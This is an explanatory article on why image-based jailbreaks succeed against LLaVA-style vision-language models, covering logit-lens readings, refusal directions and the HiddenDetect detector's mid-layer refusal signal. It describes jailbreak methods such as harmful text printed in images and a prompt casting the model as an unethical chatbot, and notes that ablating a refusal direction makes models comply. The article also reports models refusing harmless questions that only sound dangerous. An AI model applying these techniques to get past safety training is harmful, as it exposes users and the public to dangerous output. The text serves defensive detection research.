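# Safety awareness that rises in the middle layers of vision-language models and fades before the output

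## How can one see what a vision-language model makes of an input before it answers?

A vision-language model is a language model that accepts images as well as text, so people use it to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about screenshots. Developers train the underlying language model to refuse some requests, such as those for instructions to build a weapon, but this training works less well when the input includes images. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a safety-trained model to give a harmful answer. One of the simplest jailbreaks for a vision-language model is to write the harmful phrase in an image and ask for the details in innocuous words.

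Researchers who looked inside open models during such inputs found a pattern that is not visible in the final answers. Around the middle of the network, the internal values for unsafe inputs lean more towards the vocabulary of refusal than the values for safe inputs do. This difference shrinks closer to the output. Whether the measurements show that the model detects the danger and then loses that information depends on exactly what they measure, and at which point in the model.

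### From the picture to the first word

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced LLaVA in *Visual Instruction Tuning* and released its weights, code and training data. Anyone can therefore run the model and record every intermediate value, which makes it well suited to this kind of study.

In one test prompt from *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the image shows a heading about setting up an illegal surveillance system, followed by an empty numbered list. The accompanying text only asks the model to write detailed content for each item, without mentioning surveillance. The harm is *implicit* because only the image conveys it, whereas *explicit* harm appears in the text prompt itself.

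The image goes first to the *vision encoder*, a network that turns pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). LLaVA uses the encoder of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The resulting 24-by-24 grid gives the 576 visual tokens that *Visual Funnel* (2025) lists for this model.

The language model cannot use these vectors directly, so a small network, the *projector*, converts each one into a vector of the same length as the model's word vectors. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix *W*, so *H* = *WZ*, where *Z* is the encoder's output and *H* the visual tokens. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5.

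The visual tokens then join the text tokens in one sequence, and the language model, Vicuna, processes both with the same operations. The 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna has 32 layers and the vision encoder has 24, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The "middle layers" are the language model's layers around the sixteenth.

After each layer the model holds one vector per token, the *hidden state*. A layer does not replace this vector but adds to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the step for token *t* at layer *l* as

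$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. Tokens in these models can't attend to later ones, so a token halfway through the prompt contains no information about the words after it. Only the last input token can draw on the whole image and the whole text, and the model predicts its first word from that position. Researchers therefore usually record the hidden state of the last input token. "Hidden state" on its own refers to that one.

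This last token is rarely a word that the user typed. Chat models wrap each request in a template, which ends the prompt with markers that open the model's turn. When Zhao and colleagues left these markers out, the refusal rate of the text model Llama 3 on harmful instructions fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent. A reading taken at the end of the user's words can therefore differ from one taken at the end of the prompt.

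After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by the *unembedding*, a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks the first output token from them. For the surveillance request, "Sorry" as the most probable token would point to a refusal, and "1" would point to the start of a list. Other openings are harder to classify. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) gives "I" as an example of a token that opens refusals in text models, but "I" also opens many helpful answers.

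### Refusals learned on text

LLaVA's own training does little to teach refusal. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projection matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained the projection matrix and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object positions. They kept the vision encoder frozen in both stages.

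In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note that mainstream training of this kind includes few toxic samples and no additional safety tuning. They infer that a vision-language model inherits most of its safety from its language model. Their measurements support this for text. They collected 20,531 harmful images, generated a caption for each, and asked models to describe the harmful content from either the caption or the picture. On captions about guns, the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct avoided a toxic response in 52.46 percent of cases, and the LLaVA-1.6 model built on it did so in 51.94 percent. When given the pictures instead, the same LLaVA model avoided a toxic response in 1.95 percent of cases.

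Describing a gun in a photograph is hardly a serious harm, so the absolute rates are of little use for judging how the model handles dangerous requests. The near-identical figures on text are better evidence, and they show that visual training left the inherited refusals roughly unchanged. Those refusals remained weak, and the model gave a toxic response to almost half of the gun captions.

### Three ways to read a layer

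For the last input token alone, a 32-layer model produces 32 successive hidden states, each a list of several thousand numbers. The *logit lens* makes them legible by applying the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state as if the layer were the last. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

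where LayerNorm is a rescaling step and *W*<sub>U</sub> the unembedding. This amounts to setting to zero everything that the remaining layers would have added. The trick can work because each layer adds to a running sum, which tends to keep intermediate vectors in roughly the format of the final one. It needs no training and gives its result in words. If "sorry" climbs the ranking at layer 20, one sees it at once.

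That match is much rougher in some models than in others. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens systematically favours some tokens over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over the vocabulary differed from the final layer's by about 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from another family, Pythia, differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top-ranked token was often the input token itself in more than half of the layers. Belrose and colleagues warn against reading the sequence of layers as a belief that the model updates. If no refusal word ranks high at some layer, the layer may carry no tendency to refuse, or may carry one in a form that the unembedding does not pick up.

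Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, inserts a learned correction at each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

They fit the matrix *A* and the vector *b* so that the lens's output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The lens therefore estimates what the model will finally predict, and it is not trained to show information that later layers discard. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model from the family that LLaVA builds on, though they tested this only on text.

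One can also leave the vocabulary aside. Take the hidden states of two groups of inputs at one layer, average each group, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a *direction* in the space of hidden states. With refused requests *R* and answered requests *N* as the groups, it is the *refusal direction*:

$$r^{l} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h^{l}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h^{l}(x)$$

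The *harmfulness direction* separates the hidden states of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues found that it differs from the refusal direction in text models. Researchers can compare a new input with either direction by computing the cosine similarity between the input's hidden state and that direction, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The values are often small even when they are informative. Epifantsev and colleagues measured a similarity to the refusal direction of about 0.03 for benign inputs and 0.34 for harmful ones at layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B.

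Researchers can also add a direction to the hidden states, or remove it, and watch how the answers change. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), removing the refusal direction at every layer and token position made chat models comply with harmful requests they otherwise refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is much stronger evidence than measurement alone because it shows that changing the direction changes behaviour, though the experiment used only text.

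The choice of examples still affects the result. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds that the directions are geometrically distinct, though those for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals due to lack of ability. Images can also skew the result. If every harmful example contains printed words and no harmless one does, the difference between the averages will partly measure the presence of printed words.

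A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to test whether they carry a given distinction. To probe for harm, they label inputs as harmful or harmless, fit a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers that separates the two groups, and check it on new inputs. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. It attributes this to the last layer's task, which was to separate those same classes. A vision-language model's last layer has to predict the next token, not separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, so a probe for harm could lose accuracy in the late layers without any fault in the model's safety training.

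High accuracy can also mislead, because a probe may memorise its training examples. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a control for this, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. A main limitation, in his view, is that researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, so its success shows that the hidden states contain the information but not whether the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still urge caution about what one can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

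The methods can therefore give different results for the same layer and both be correct. At layer 30, a probe might separate harmful from harmless inputs perfectly while no refusal word ranks near the top in the logit lens, because a layer can contain information about harm without a tendency to say "sorry". The usual term, *safety awareness*, obscures this difference. Jiang and colleagues call a layer "safety-aware" if its logit-lens reading leans further towards refusal words for unsafe inputs than for safe ones. The term refers only to that numerical difference and doesn't imply that the model experiences anything.

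### Test sets and scores

Three collections of jailbreaks recur in this research. FigStep draws harmful text as an image and pairs it with a neutral prompt, as in the surveillance example. MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful requests with images of printed text, pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, or a combination of the two. HADES moves an instruction's harmful words from the text into the image and adds a generated picture that amplifies the harm. Printed text mainly tests how a model handles words that arrive through the vision encoder, while a generated scene also requires the model to work out what the scene depicts.

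The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. (Xu and colleagues report its counterpart, the defence success rate, in the figures on guns.) Papers differ in how they judge the answers. Zhao and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", whereas Xu and colleagues used the language model LLaMA-2-7B to classify answers as toxic or not. A bland description of the picture is neither a refusal by the first method nor toxic by the second, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

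*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the performance of a detector rather than the model's answers. The detector gives each input a score, and the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe input scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold later chosen for raising an alarm.

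The score depends heavily on the choice of safe inputs. For the image tests, Jiang and colleagues took theirs from MM-Vet, a benchmark of general abilities, so part of a high score could reflect the kind of image rather than its harmfulness. They guarded against this in the text tests by having half of their 300 harmless queries imitate FigStep's step-by-step form.

A model can have both a high AUROC and a high attack success rate, which means its hidden states distinguish unsafe inputs from safe ones but it still gives harmful answers. Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens to score each layer by its similarity to a fixed set of refusal-related tokens, then subtracted the average score for safe inputs from the average for unsafe ones. The difference rises in the middle layers and declines before the output. They interpret this to mean that the middle layers detect the harm and the later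 layers dilute the signal as the model balances the relevance of its response against safety.

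## Where does the refusal signal rise and fall in LLaVA?

Jiang and colleagues found the refusal signal's rise and decline while building HiddenDetect, a detector that flags dangerous prompts before the model produces its first word. To build it, they had to find the layers where unsafe prompts differ most from safe ones. They tested the detector on three vision-language models, but the layer range they report is for LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, a successor to LLaVA-1.5 that uses the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as its language model.

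### From refusal words to one number per layer

Jiang and colleagues first built a list of refusal-related tokens. They ran the model on harmful image-text prompts, such as a picture of a weapon with a question about how to assemble it, and took the most frequent refusal-related tokens from its responses, including "sorry", "unable" and "cannot". They then applied the logit lens to the last input token at every layer and added any new refusal-related tokens among the five highest-scoring. They repeated this until they found no substantial additions.

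The printed list has 20 tokens, some of them word fragments. Six express regret: "sorry", "Sorry", "sadly", "shame", "unfortunate" and "unfortunately". Eleven refer to harm or danger: "illegal", "criminal", "crim", "harmful", "dangerous", "deadly", "warning", "caution", "alarm", "explicit" and "conspiracy". The other three are "contrary", "shouldn" and "Subject". The list does not include "unable" or "cannot". A high score can therefore mean that a layer's reading leans towards "illegal" rather than an apology, which matters when interpreting the late layers.

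To turn the list into a measurement, they built a *refusal vector* *r* with one entry per vocabulary token, 1 for every token on the list and 0 for all others. At each layer *l*, the logit lens gives a vector *z*<sub>l</sub> of token scores with the same length. The *refusal-token score* of the layer is the cosine similarity between the two:

$$F_l = \frac{z_l \cdot r}{\|z_l\|\,\|r\|} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} z_{l,t}}{\sqrt{20}\;\|z_l\|}$$

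where *T* is the token list. The second form follows because *r* contains 20 ones and so has length √20. In words, *F*<sub>l</sub> is the sum of the scores of the listed tokens, relative to the size of all the token scores together. The values are tiny. In the diagram of the method that Jiang and colleagues published, the sample scores lie between −0.002 and 0.020.

### Which layers the detector keeps

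A single score says little, because any prompt has some similarity to the refusal vector. Jiang and colleagues therefore average the score over a small set of unsafe prompts, do the same for a small set of safe ones, and subtract:

$$F'_l = F_{\text{unsafe},\,l} - F_{\text{safe},\,l}$$

This is the *refusal discrepancy*. They report that many layers beyond the early ones are safety-aware, with a discrepancy above zero. To choose layers for the detector, they set a higher bar, which is the discrepancy at the final layer. With *L* layers numbered from 0, the final layer is *L* − 1, and the range runs from *s* to *e*:

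$$s = \min\{\,l \mid F'_l > F'_{L-1}\,\}, \qquad e = \max\{\,l \mid F'_l > F'_{L-1}\,\}$$

Consider a model with six layers. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Layer | Average score, unsafe | Average score, safe | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
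| 5 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The discrepancy is positive in layers 1 to 5, so all five count as safety-aware. Only layers 2, 3 and 4 have a discrepancy above the final layer's 0.004, so *s* = 2 and *e* = 4. The rule sets only the first and last layers of the range, so a layer between them is included even if its discrepancy is low.

The detector then combines a prompt's scores over the selected layers with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring layers and sums the results. With the invented numbers, the average unsafe prompt gets (0.012 + 0.017)/2 + (0.017 + 0.018)/2 = 0.032, and the average safe prompt gets 0.0115. A threshold of 0.02 would flag the unsafe prompt and let the safe one through.

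The discrepancy in the example drops by 0.008 between layers 3 and 5, mostly because the safe score rises by 0.007. The unsafe score falls by only 0.001. The discrepancy can therefore decline even when the refusal signal on unsafe prompts hardly weakens.

The rule also depends on the discrepancy declining by the final layer. A layer qualifies only if its discrepancy exceeds the final layer's, so no layer would qualify if the discrepancy were largest there.

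### Layers 16 to 29

For LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, the rule selects layers 16 to 29. These are the second half of the model's 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31) except the last two, so "middle layers" describes them only loosely.

If Jiang and colleagues applied the rule as they wrote it, no layer from 0 to 15 has a larger discrepancy than the final layer, because otherwise the range would have started earlier. So although the difference between unsafe and safe prompts fades after its peak, at the output it is still at least as large as anywhere in the first half of the network.

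The curve behind this choice comes from twelve prompts. Four of the six unsafe ones include an image:

- Two images have a phrase at the bottom, one about hacking and one about an illegal online gambling operation, and the text asks for the steps of the activity.
- One image shows a magazine, and the text asks for a pornographic story for it.
- One is the FigStep image about illegal surveillance.

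The other two unsafe prompts are text only. One puts time pressure on the model to explain how to manipulate medical records. The second tells it to play a chatbot without ethics and then asks how a government could carry out ethnic cleansing.

The safe set has the same split. Four prompts are requests about an image: for the value of *x* in an equation, the fruit to the right of the plums, a short introduction to a painting, and any animal other than sheep. The other two are text-only requests, one for a birthday cake recipe and one for a description of a bunny in a field of flowers.

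Twelve prompts are enough to choose a range of layers for a detector, and that choice can then be tested on larger sets. They are weak evidence for a claim about how the model works, since each prompt contributes a sixth of its group's average. The groups also differ in the kind of answer they call for. Three of the four safe image questions need only a word or two, while the unsafe prompts ask for steps, stories or detailed content. The first word of a suitable answer would therefore differ between the groups even if none of the prompts were harmful, and the model selects that first word in the late layers.

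Half of the unsafe prompts also state the harm in the text, so the discrepancy curve averages over explicit and implicit harm. The curve also doesn't separate the prompts that the model refused from those it answered, so it can't show by itself that the signal fades more when the model answers.

### Layers 22 to 24, and a sentence that does not fit

Jiang and colleagues studied the same model with more data, comparing FigStep image jailbreaks (harmful) with questions from MM-Vet (harmless). For each layer, they plotted every prompt along two axes, the refusal vector and a perpendicular vector that captures the content of the query. In the early layers, the two groups overlap along the refusal axis. By layer 10 the harmful prompts have moved towards refusal, and the separation is greatest at layers 22 to 24, around three quarters of the way through the network.

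In their next sentence, Jiang and colleagues report that the *benign* queries project more strongly on refusal in these layers. Taken literally, this contradicts the detector, which flags a prompt as unsafe when its refusal-token scores are high. It also conflicts with their statement that the harmful prompts move towards refusal from layer 10 on, and with the detector's success on the same model with prompts from the same two sources. The most likely explanation is that they wrote "benign" where they meant "malicious". The sentence appears in both the fourth version of the preprint and the version published at the ACL conference in 2025, so it isn't reliable evidence that either kind of query projects more strongly.

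Their description of the final layer is easier to reconcile with the rest. They write that the projections there are higher, but that many malicious queries still score lower than benign ones. If they mean that both groups' scores have risen, this matches the invented example, where the groups move closer together because the safe prompts' scores catch up.

### How well the score detects attacks

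On LLaVA, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep's images. It reached 0.976 on the text versions of FigStep's requests and 0.868 on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe text prompts designed to reveal exaggerated caution. Its average across the four was 0.922, compared with 0.798 for GradSafe, the best of the seven other methods that Jiang and colleagues list for LLaVA. The detector averaged 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL.

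Versions 1 and 4 of the preprint label two columns of the results table differently, and the numbers here follow version 4. These numbers are labeled AUROC in that version's table and in the published paper, but version 4's text labels them AUPRC, a different measure based on precision and recall.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) independently tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA and found much weaker detection, with an AUROC of 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.577 on FigStep, which is close to guessing. The second test took its safe examples from a newer edition of MM-Vet than the first, but the fall from 0.846 to 0.577 on FigStep is still large. FigStep is also the clearest case of harm that only the image conveys.

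The same comparison included a much simpler detector that uses no refusal words. It measures how far the hidden state at layer 16 lies from the hidden states of harmless prompts, adjusted for how widely those are spread. This reached 0.996 on FigStep, so the hidden states differ clearly between the two sets of prompts even where the refusal-token score barely differs. The difference may reflect unfamiliar inputs rather than the model recognising harm, because detectors trained only on harmless examples tend to confuse the two, according to the paper. An image of a numbered list could stand out among MM-Vet's photographs for that reason alone.

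### Leaving layers out of the score

To check their choice of layers, Jiang and colleagues compared detection scores computed from layers 16 to 29, from all layers, and from all layers except 16 to 29. They used a plain sum here instead of the trapezoidal rule and took the safe examples from MM-Vet in every case.

| Layers in the score | FigStep, text | FigStep, images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
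| 16–29 | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |
| All | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| All except 16–29 | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |

The selected layers do best on every set, and on FigStep's images the remaining layers do no better than chance. This is good evidence that the refusal-token score is most useful between layers 16 and 29. It isn't evidence that these layers cause refusals, because the experiment changed only which layers' scores went into the sum. The model would have given the same answers in all three cases.

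The bottom row also doesn't show that the signal is gone by the end of the network, because it combines layers 0 to 15 with layers 30 and 31. In a plain sum, the sixteen early layers can easily outweigh the two late ones. A score from layers 30 and 31 alone would have tested the late decline directly.

### Scaling the weights

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues changed the model by multiplying the weights of the selected layers by a constant, then counted how many harmless requests it refused. They took the method from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a study of text models.

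Multiplying a layer's weights by a factor slightly above 1 amplifies what the layer adds to the running sum. The factor has to stay close to 1 because larger changes disrupt the model. When Li and colleagues scaled layers 7 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 1.2, the number of malicious queries the model tended to answer fell from 29 to 9.

That number changed very little when Li and colleagues moved the edges of the range, so they switched to a more sensitive measure, the number of harmless questions the model refuses. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse such questions because they sound dangerous, as with "How to kill the process", which is about stopping a computer program. If amplifying a layer produces more of these mistaken refusals, Li and colleagues take the layer to be relevant to safety.

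*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) describes this link between scaling and safety as an assumption. Conversely, according to the paper, amplifying layers that are irrelevant to safety should dilute the effect of the relevant ones and so make mistaken refusals rarer.

Jiang and colleagues used harmless queries that contain malicious-sounding words and paired all of them with the same harmless image. They report the number of refusals for the whole range and for each half of it:

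| Scaling factor | Layers 16–22 | Layers 23–29 | Layers 16–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 1.1 | 40 | 43 | 47 |
| 1.2 | 39 | 44 | 49 |

Scaling all 14 layers raised refusals from 33 to 47 and then to 49, an increase of about half. The weights in these layers therefore influence how often the model refuses. At a factor of 1.2, the two halves of this range add 6 and 11 refusals when scaled separately and 16 when scaled together.

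The result is weaker evidence on whether layers 16 to 29 are special, since all three ranges lie inside the selected one. Scaling layers 2 to 15 might have produced just as many refusals, and in the text model the effective layers were 7 to 12. The test also counts refusals of harmless questions, which are the wrong kind of error for explaining jailbreaks. A model that refuses more of these questions has become more cautious, but not necessarily better at noticing harm in an image. A more relevant test would scale the same layers on FigStep prompts and count harmful answers.

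### A later and weaker peak on jailbreaks

The discrepancy compares unsafe prompts with safe ones. Jiang and colleagues also tracked the refusal-token score on its own for four kinds of harmful request: direct requests in text, direct requests with a matching picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion, jailbreaks in text, and jailbreaks with a generated picture. A jailbreak asks indirectly for what a direct request states plainly.

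Both kinds of direct request scored higher than the jailbreaks at every layer. For the jailbreaks, the score was low in the early and middle layers and peaked close to the output. The peak came even later when the jailbreak included a generated picture. The paper also reports a strong correlation between later peaks and higher attack success rates. If this correlation was calculated from the four kinds of query in the paper's figure, it is based on four data points.

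They attribute the delay to extra processing. On their account, the model has to convert an indirect request into its direct form before it can respond to the harm in it. An image adds another step, because the model has to combine the picture and text first. Refusal then starts later and has fewer layers in which to build up.

One of the paper's results limits this explanation. Direct requests with a picture kept high scores throughout, although LLaVA has to process the picture there too, so having an image to process is not enough to weaken the signal. With or without a picture, direct requests state the harm in the text, and a model that learned its refusals from text would be expected to respond to that.

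### How both peaks can exist

The discrepancy peaks well before the output and then declines. The score on jailbreaks peaks close to the output, but the two results are compatible.

The discrepancy is the unsafe score minus the safe score, so it also depends on the safe prompts. In the invented example, the unsafe score peaks at layer 4, but the discrepancy peaks at layer 3 because the safe score rises faster than the unsafe score after that layer.

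The curves were also measured on different prompts. Several of the six unsafe prompts used to compute the discrepancy have harm stated in the text. If the score rises early and strongly on those, the average can peak in the middle layers even though the score peaks late on image jailbreaks.

The two results suggest different accounts of why a jailbreak works, though. The declining discrepancy suggests that the model had a clear refusal signal and lost it. The late peak suggests that on jailbreaks the signal was too weak in the middle layers to fade much afterwards, and appeared only when few layers remained. For image jailbreaks, the second account has more direct support because it comes from curves for jailbreaks alone, while the first comes from an average over a mixed set of six prompts.

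### Do the late layers trade safety for a useful answer?

Jiang and colleagues favour the first account when they discuss the discrepancy. They say the model detects harm in "mid-level multimodal fusion layers", and that this signal is diluted in "later decoding stages" as the model weighs relevance against safety. The published version keeps this explanation word for word. However, all their measurements come from the last input token, so these "later decoding stages" are the late layers of a single pass through the network.

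The idea is plausible, but none of the experiments tests it. A model trained both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them has two competing tendencies, and the late layers have to produce one first word. The discrepancy curve only shows that the two groups of prompts move closer together. A test would have to keep the harm constant and vary how strongly the prompt calls for a helpful answer, or weaken the late layers and check whether refusals return.

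LLaVA has no separate module for fusing image and text, since every layer of its language model processes both kinds of token. The evidence that layers 16 to 29 play a special part in fusing the two is their high refusal discrepancy, which is also the observation that fusion is meant to explain.

A simpler possible explanation involves no conflict between safety and helpfulness. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compares layers using pairs of nearly identical prompts, one benign and one malicious, and measures how well the hidden states separate them. The middle layers did best here too, although this method doesn't use a list of refusal words. The paper attributes this to final layers often being too specialised for the original training task. If so, information about harm would become harder to read there whether or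 not the prompt calls for a helpful answer. This explanation is also untested, but it would apply to almost any property of the input, whereas a trade-off between safety and helpfulness should show up only on harmful requests.

The scaling test comes closest to evidence on dilution, and it points slightly against it. Amplifying layers 23 to 29 raised the number of refusals from 33 to 44, while amplifying layers 16 to 22 raised it to 39. Layers 25 to 29 come after the greatest separation between harmful and harmless prompts. If they worked against refusal, amplifying layers 23 to 29 should have lowered the number of refusals, or at least raised it less than amplifying layers 16 to 22. This evidence is weak because layers 23 and 24 may account for the increase and the prompts were harmless. The test also left out layers 30 and 31, the only two layers at the end of the network that the detector's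 rule excludes.

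## Is the late decline real, or does it come from how the layers are read?

Saying that the late layers *suppress* a refusal means that the middle layers hold something that would have led to a refusal and that later layers remove it. The refusal discrepancy can fall without any such removal, because its value also depends on which words are on the token list, how large the other token scores are, and how well the logit lens suits the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues did not vary any of these, so any estimate of how much each matters in LLaVA is an inference from their formula and word list, supported by experiments on text models.

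### "Sorry" is the only listed word that would naturally open a refusal

The logit lens, applied to the last input token, ranks candidates for the first word of the reply. Near the output, the top candidates are words that can start a reply. "Criminal", "deadly" and "crim" rarely do, whether the model refuses or complies. Tokens are also case-sensitive, and only two of the 20 tokens on the list, "Sorry" and "Subject", start with a capital letter. "Sorry" is therefore the only one on the list that would naturally open a refusal.

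Many refusals don't open with "sorry". In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals of harmful prompts by the text model Qwen2.5-7B began "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" is the third token there, so the model predicts "I" at the last input token. In Llama-3.1-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues found that "I" opened 99.5 percent of refusals and only 1.7 percent of other answers. Their prompts were factual questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the other answers mostly opened with words such as "The" and "To". "I" would distinguish refusals from other answers less reliably on prompts that invite a personal reply.

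If LLaVA also opens its refusals with "I", its refusal-token score could fall as the model gets closer to refusing. A middle layer might lean towards "illegal", which is on the list of refusal tokens, and a late layer towards "I", which isn't.

*How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) describes a change of this kind in text models. Reading the layers of safety-trained models as words from the models' vocabulary showed words with a positive or negative tone at around layers 16 to 24. These gradually turned into the first words of the response. One of the models was Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, as LLaVA's language model does. On this account, negative words in the middle layers fade on the way to any reply, including a refusal.

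The middle-layer words may reflect more than recognition of a topic. In the same paper, models without safety training did not produce these emotional words in their middle layers, for either normal or malicious inputs. The words therefore seem to come from safety training, which suggests some connection with refusal. Even so, their disappearance doesn't show that the refusal has disappeared.

The way Jiang and colleagues built the list may exaggerate the middle-layer peak. A word that entered the list because it ranked among the top five at layer 20 will tend to score high at layer 20 on similar prompts. They don't report which layers supplied which words, so readers can't tell how strong this effect is. Building the list only from the openings of actual refusals would avoid this problem.

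Other papers also often mix apologies with names for harm. The list of refusal phrases in *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" alongside "illegal", "dangerous" and "harmful". But that paper searches complete responses for these phrases. Refusals often explain that the request is illegal, so a word like "illegal" is useful evidence of refusal in a complete response, but much weaker evidence when only the first token is examined.

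### A cosine can fall while the refusal scores stay the same

The refusal-token score is the sum of the listed tokens' raw scores, or *logits*, divided by √20 and by the length, or *norm*, of the whole logit vector. Suppose that the 20 refusal logits add up to 40 in two layers, but the norm is 100 in the first layer and 200 in the second (all invented numbers):

$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{20}\times 100} = 0.089 \qquad\qquad \frac{40}{\sqrt{20}\times 200} = 0.045$$

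The score halves although no refusal logit has changed. Subtracting the safe prompts' score does not fix this. If the safe prompts' refusal logits add up to 10 and the norm doubles for them too, their score falls from 0.022 to 0.011. The discrepancy then falls from 0.067 to 0.034, although the gap between the two sums is 30 in both layers.

Growth in the norm lowers the score only if the refusal logits grow by a smaller factor. Doubling every logit would double both the sum and the norm, so the cosine would stay at 0.089. The other logits also have to grow across much of the vocabulary. LLaVA's language model has about 32,000 tokens, and a norm of 100 corresponds to a typical logit of about 0.56. Doubling the norm by raising a single token, such as "I", would require a logit of about 173. A confident choice of first word is therefore not enough to produce the fall in this example, but a general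 increase in the size of the logits would be.

The cosine also differs from the token probabilities, which determine the model's reply. Adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but in the example with a norm of 100, it lowers the refusal-token score from 0.089 to 0.065 if the logits average zero. Changes in the average logit from layer to layer could therefore move the curve without making a refusal any more or less likely.

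A growing norm would also fit the higher projections that Jiang and colleagues report for the final layer. The usual projection divides the sum of the refusal logits by √20 but not by the norm. If the sum rose from 40 to 60 while the norm doubled from 100 to 200, the projection would rise from 8.9 to 13.4 and the cosine would fall from 0.089 to 0.067. Jiang and colleagues don't state whether their projections are scaled, so this is only a possible explanation. The detector already computes the sum and the norm, so plotting them separately for each layer would settle the question.

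A smaller question is whether Jiang and colleagues normalised the hidden states before applying the unembedding. Models of the Llama family normalise the final hidden state by dividing it by its overall size and then multiplying each of its numbers by a learned weight. Only the multiplication affects a cosine. Jiang and colleagues' formula multiplies the hidden state directly by the unembedding, but this may just be shorthand, since *LLM Microscope* (2025) writes the logit lens the same way. If they did leave out the normalisation, their readings would differ somewhat from the model's own predictions, even at the last layer.

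### The raw lens is a bigger problem for the rise than for the fall

Language models are generally not trained to make their intermediate hidden states readable through the unembedding. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the raw logit lens's output as highly informative in the final third of a network but often gibberish in early layers. A hidden state near the input may hold information about word positions in directions orthogonal to all those the unembedding reads.

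The lens usually works best in the final third of a model, which begins at about layer 21 in a 32-layer model. In LLaVA, the separation peaks at layers 22 to 24 and then declines, all within that final third, but it starts to rise earlier, at around layer 16. A mismatch between the lens and the hidden states therefore casts more doubt on when the signal appears than on whether it later declines.

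The lens can still be wrong in the final third of the layers. The bias towards some tokens that Belrose and colleagues found in GPT-Neo-2.7B lasted until the end of the network. But a fixed bias can't explain the LLaVA curve by itself, because if the lens raises "illegal" by the same amount on every prompt, subtracting the values for the safe prompts removes most of the error.

Subtracting safe-prompt readings from unsafe-prompt readings would not correct for a change in the lens's sensitivity between layers. Suppose the lens doubled a real difference between unsafe and safe prompts at layer 23 but showed it at its true size at layer 31. The measured difference would halve even if the real one stayed constant. No published result shows that this happens in LLaVA. The raw lens could just as well understate the difference in the middle layers, and the true decline would then be steeper than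 the measured one.

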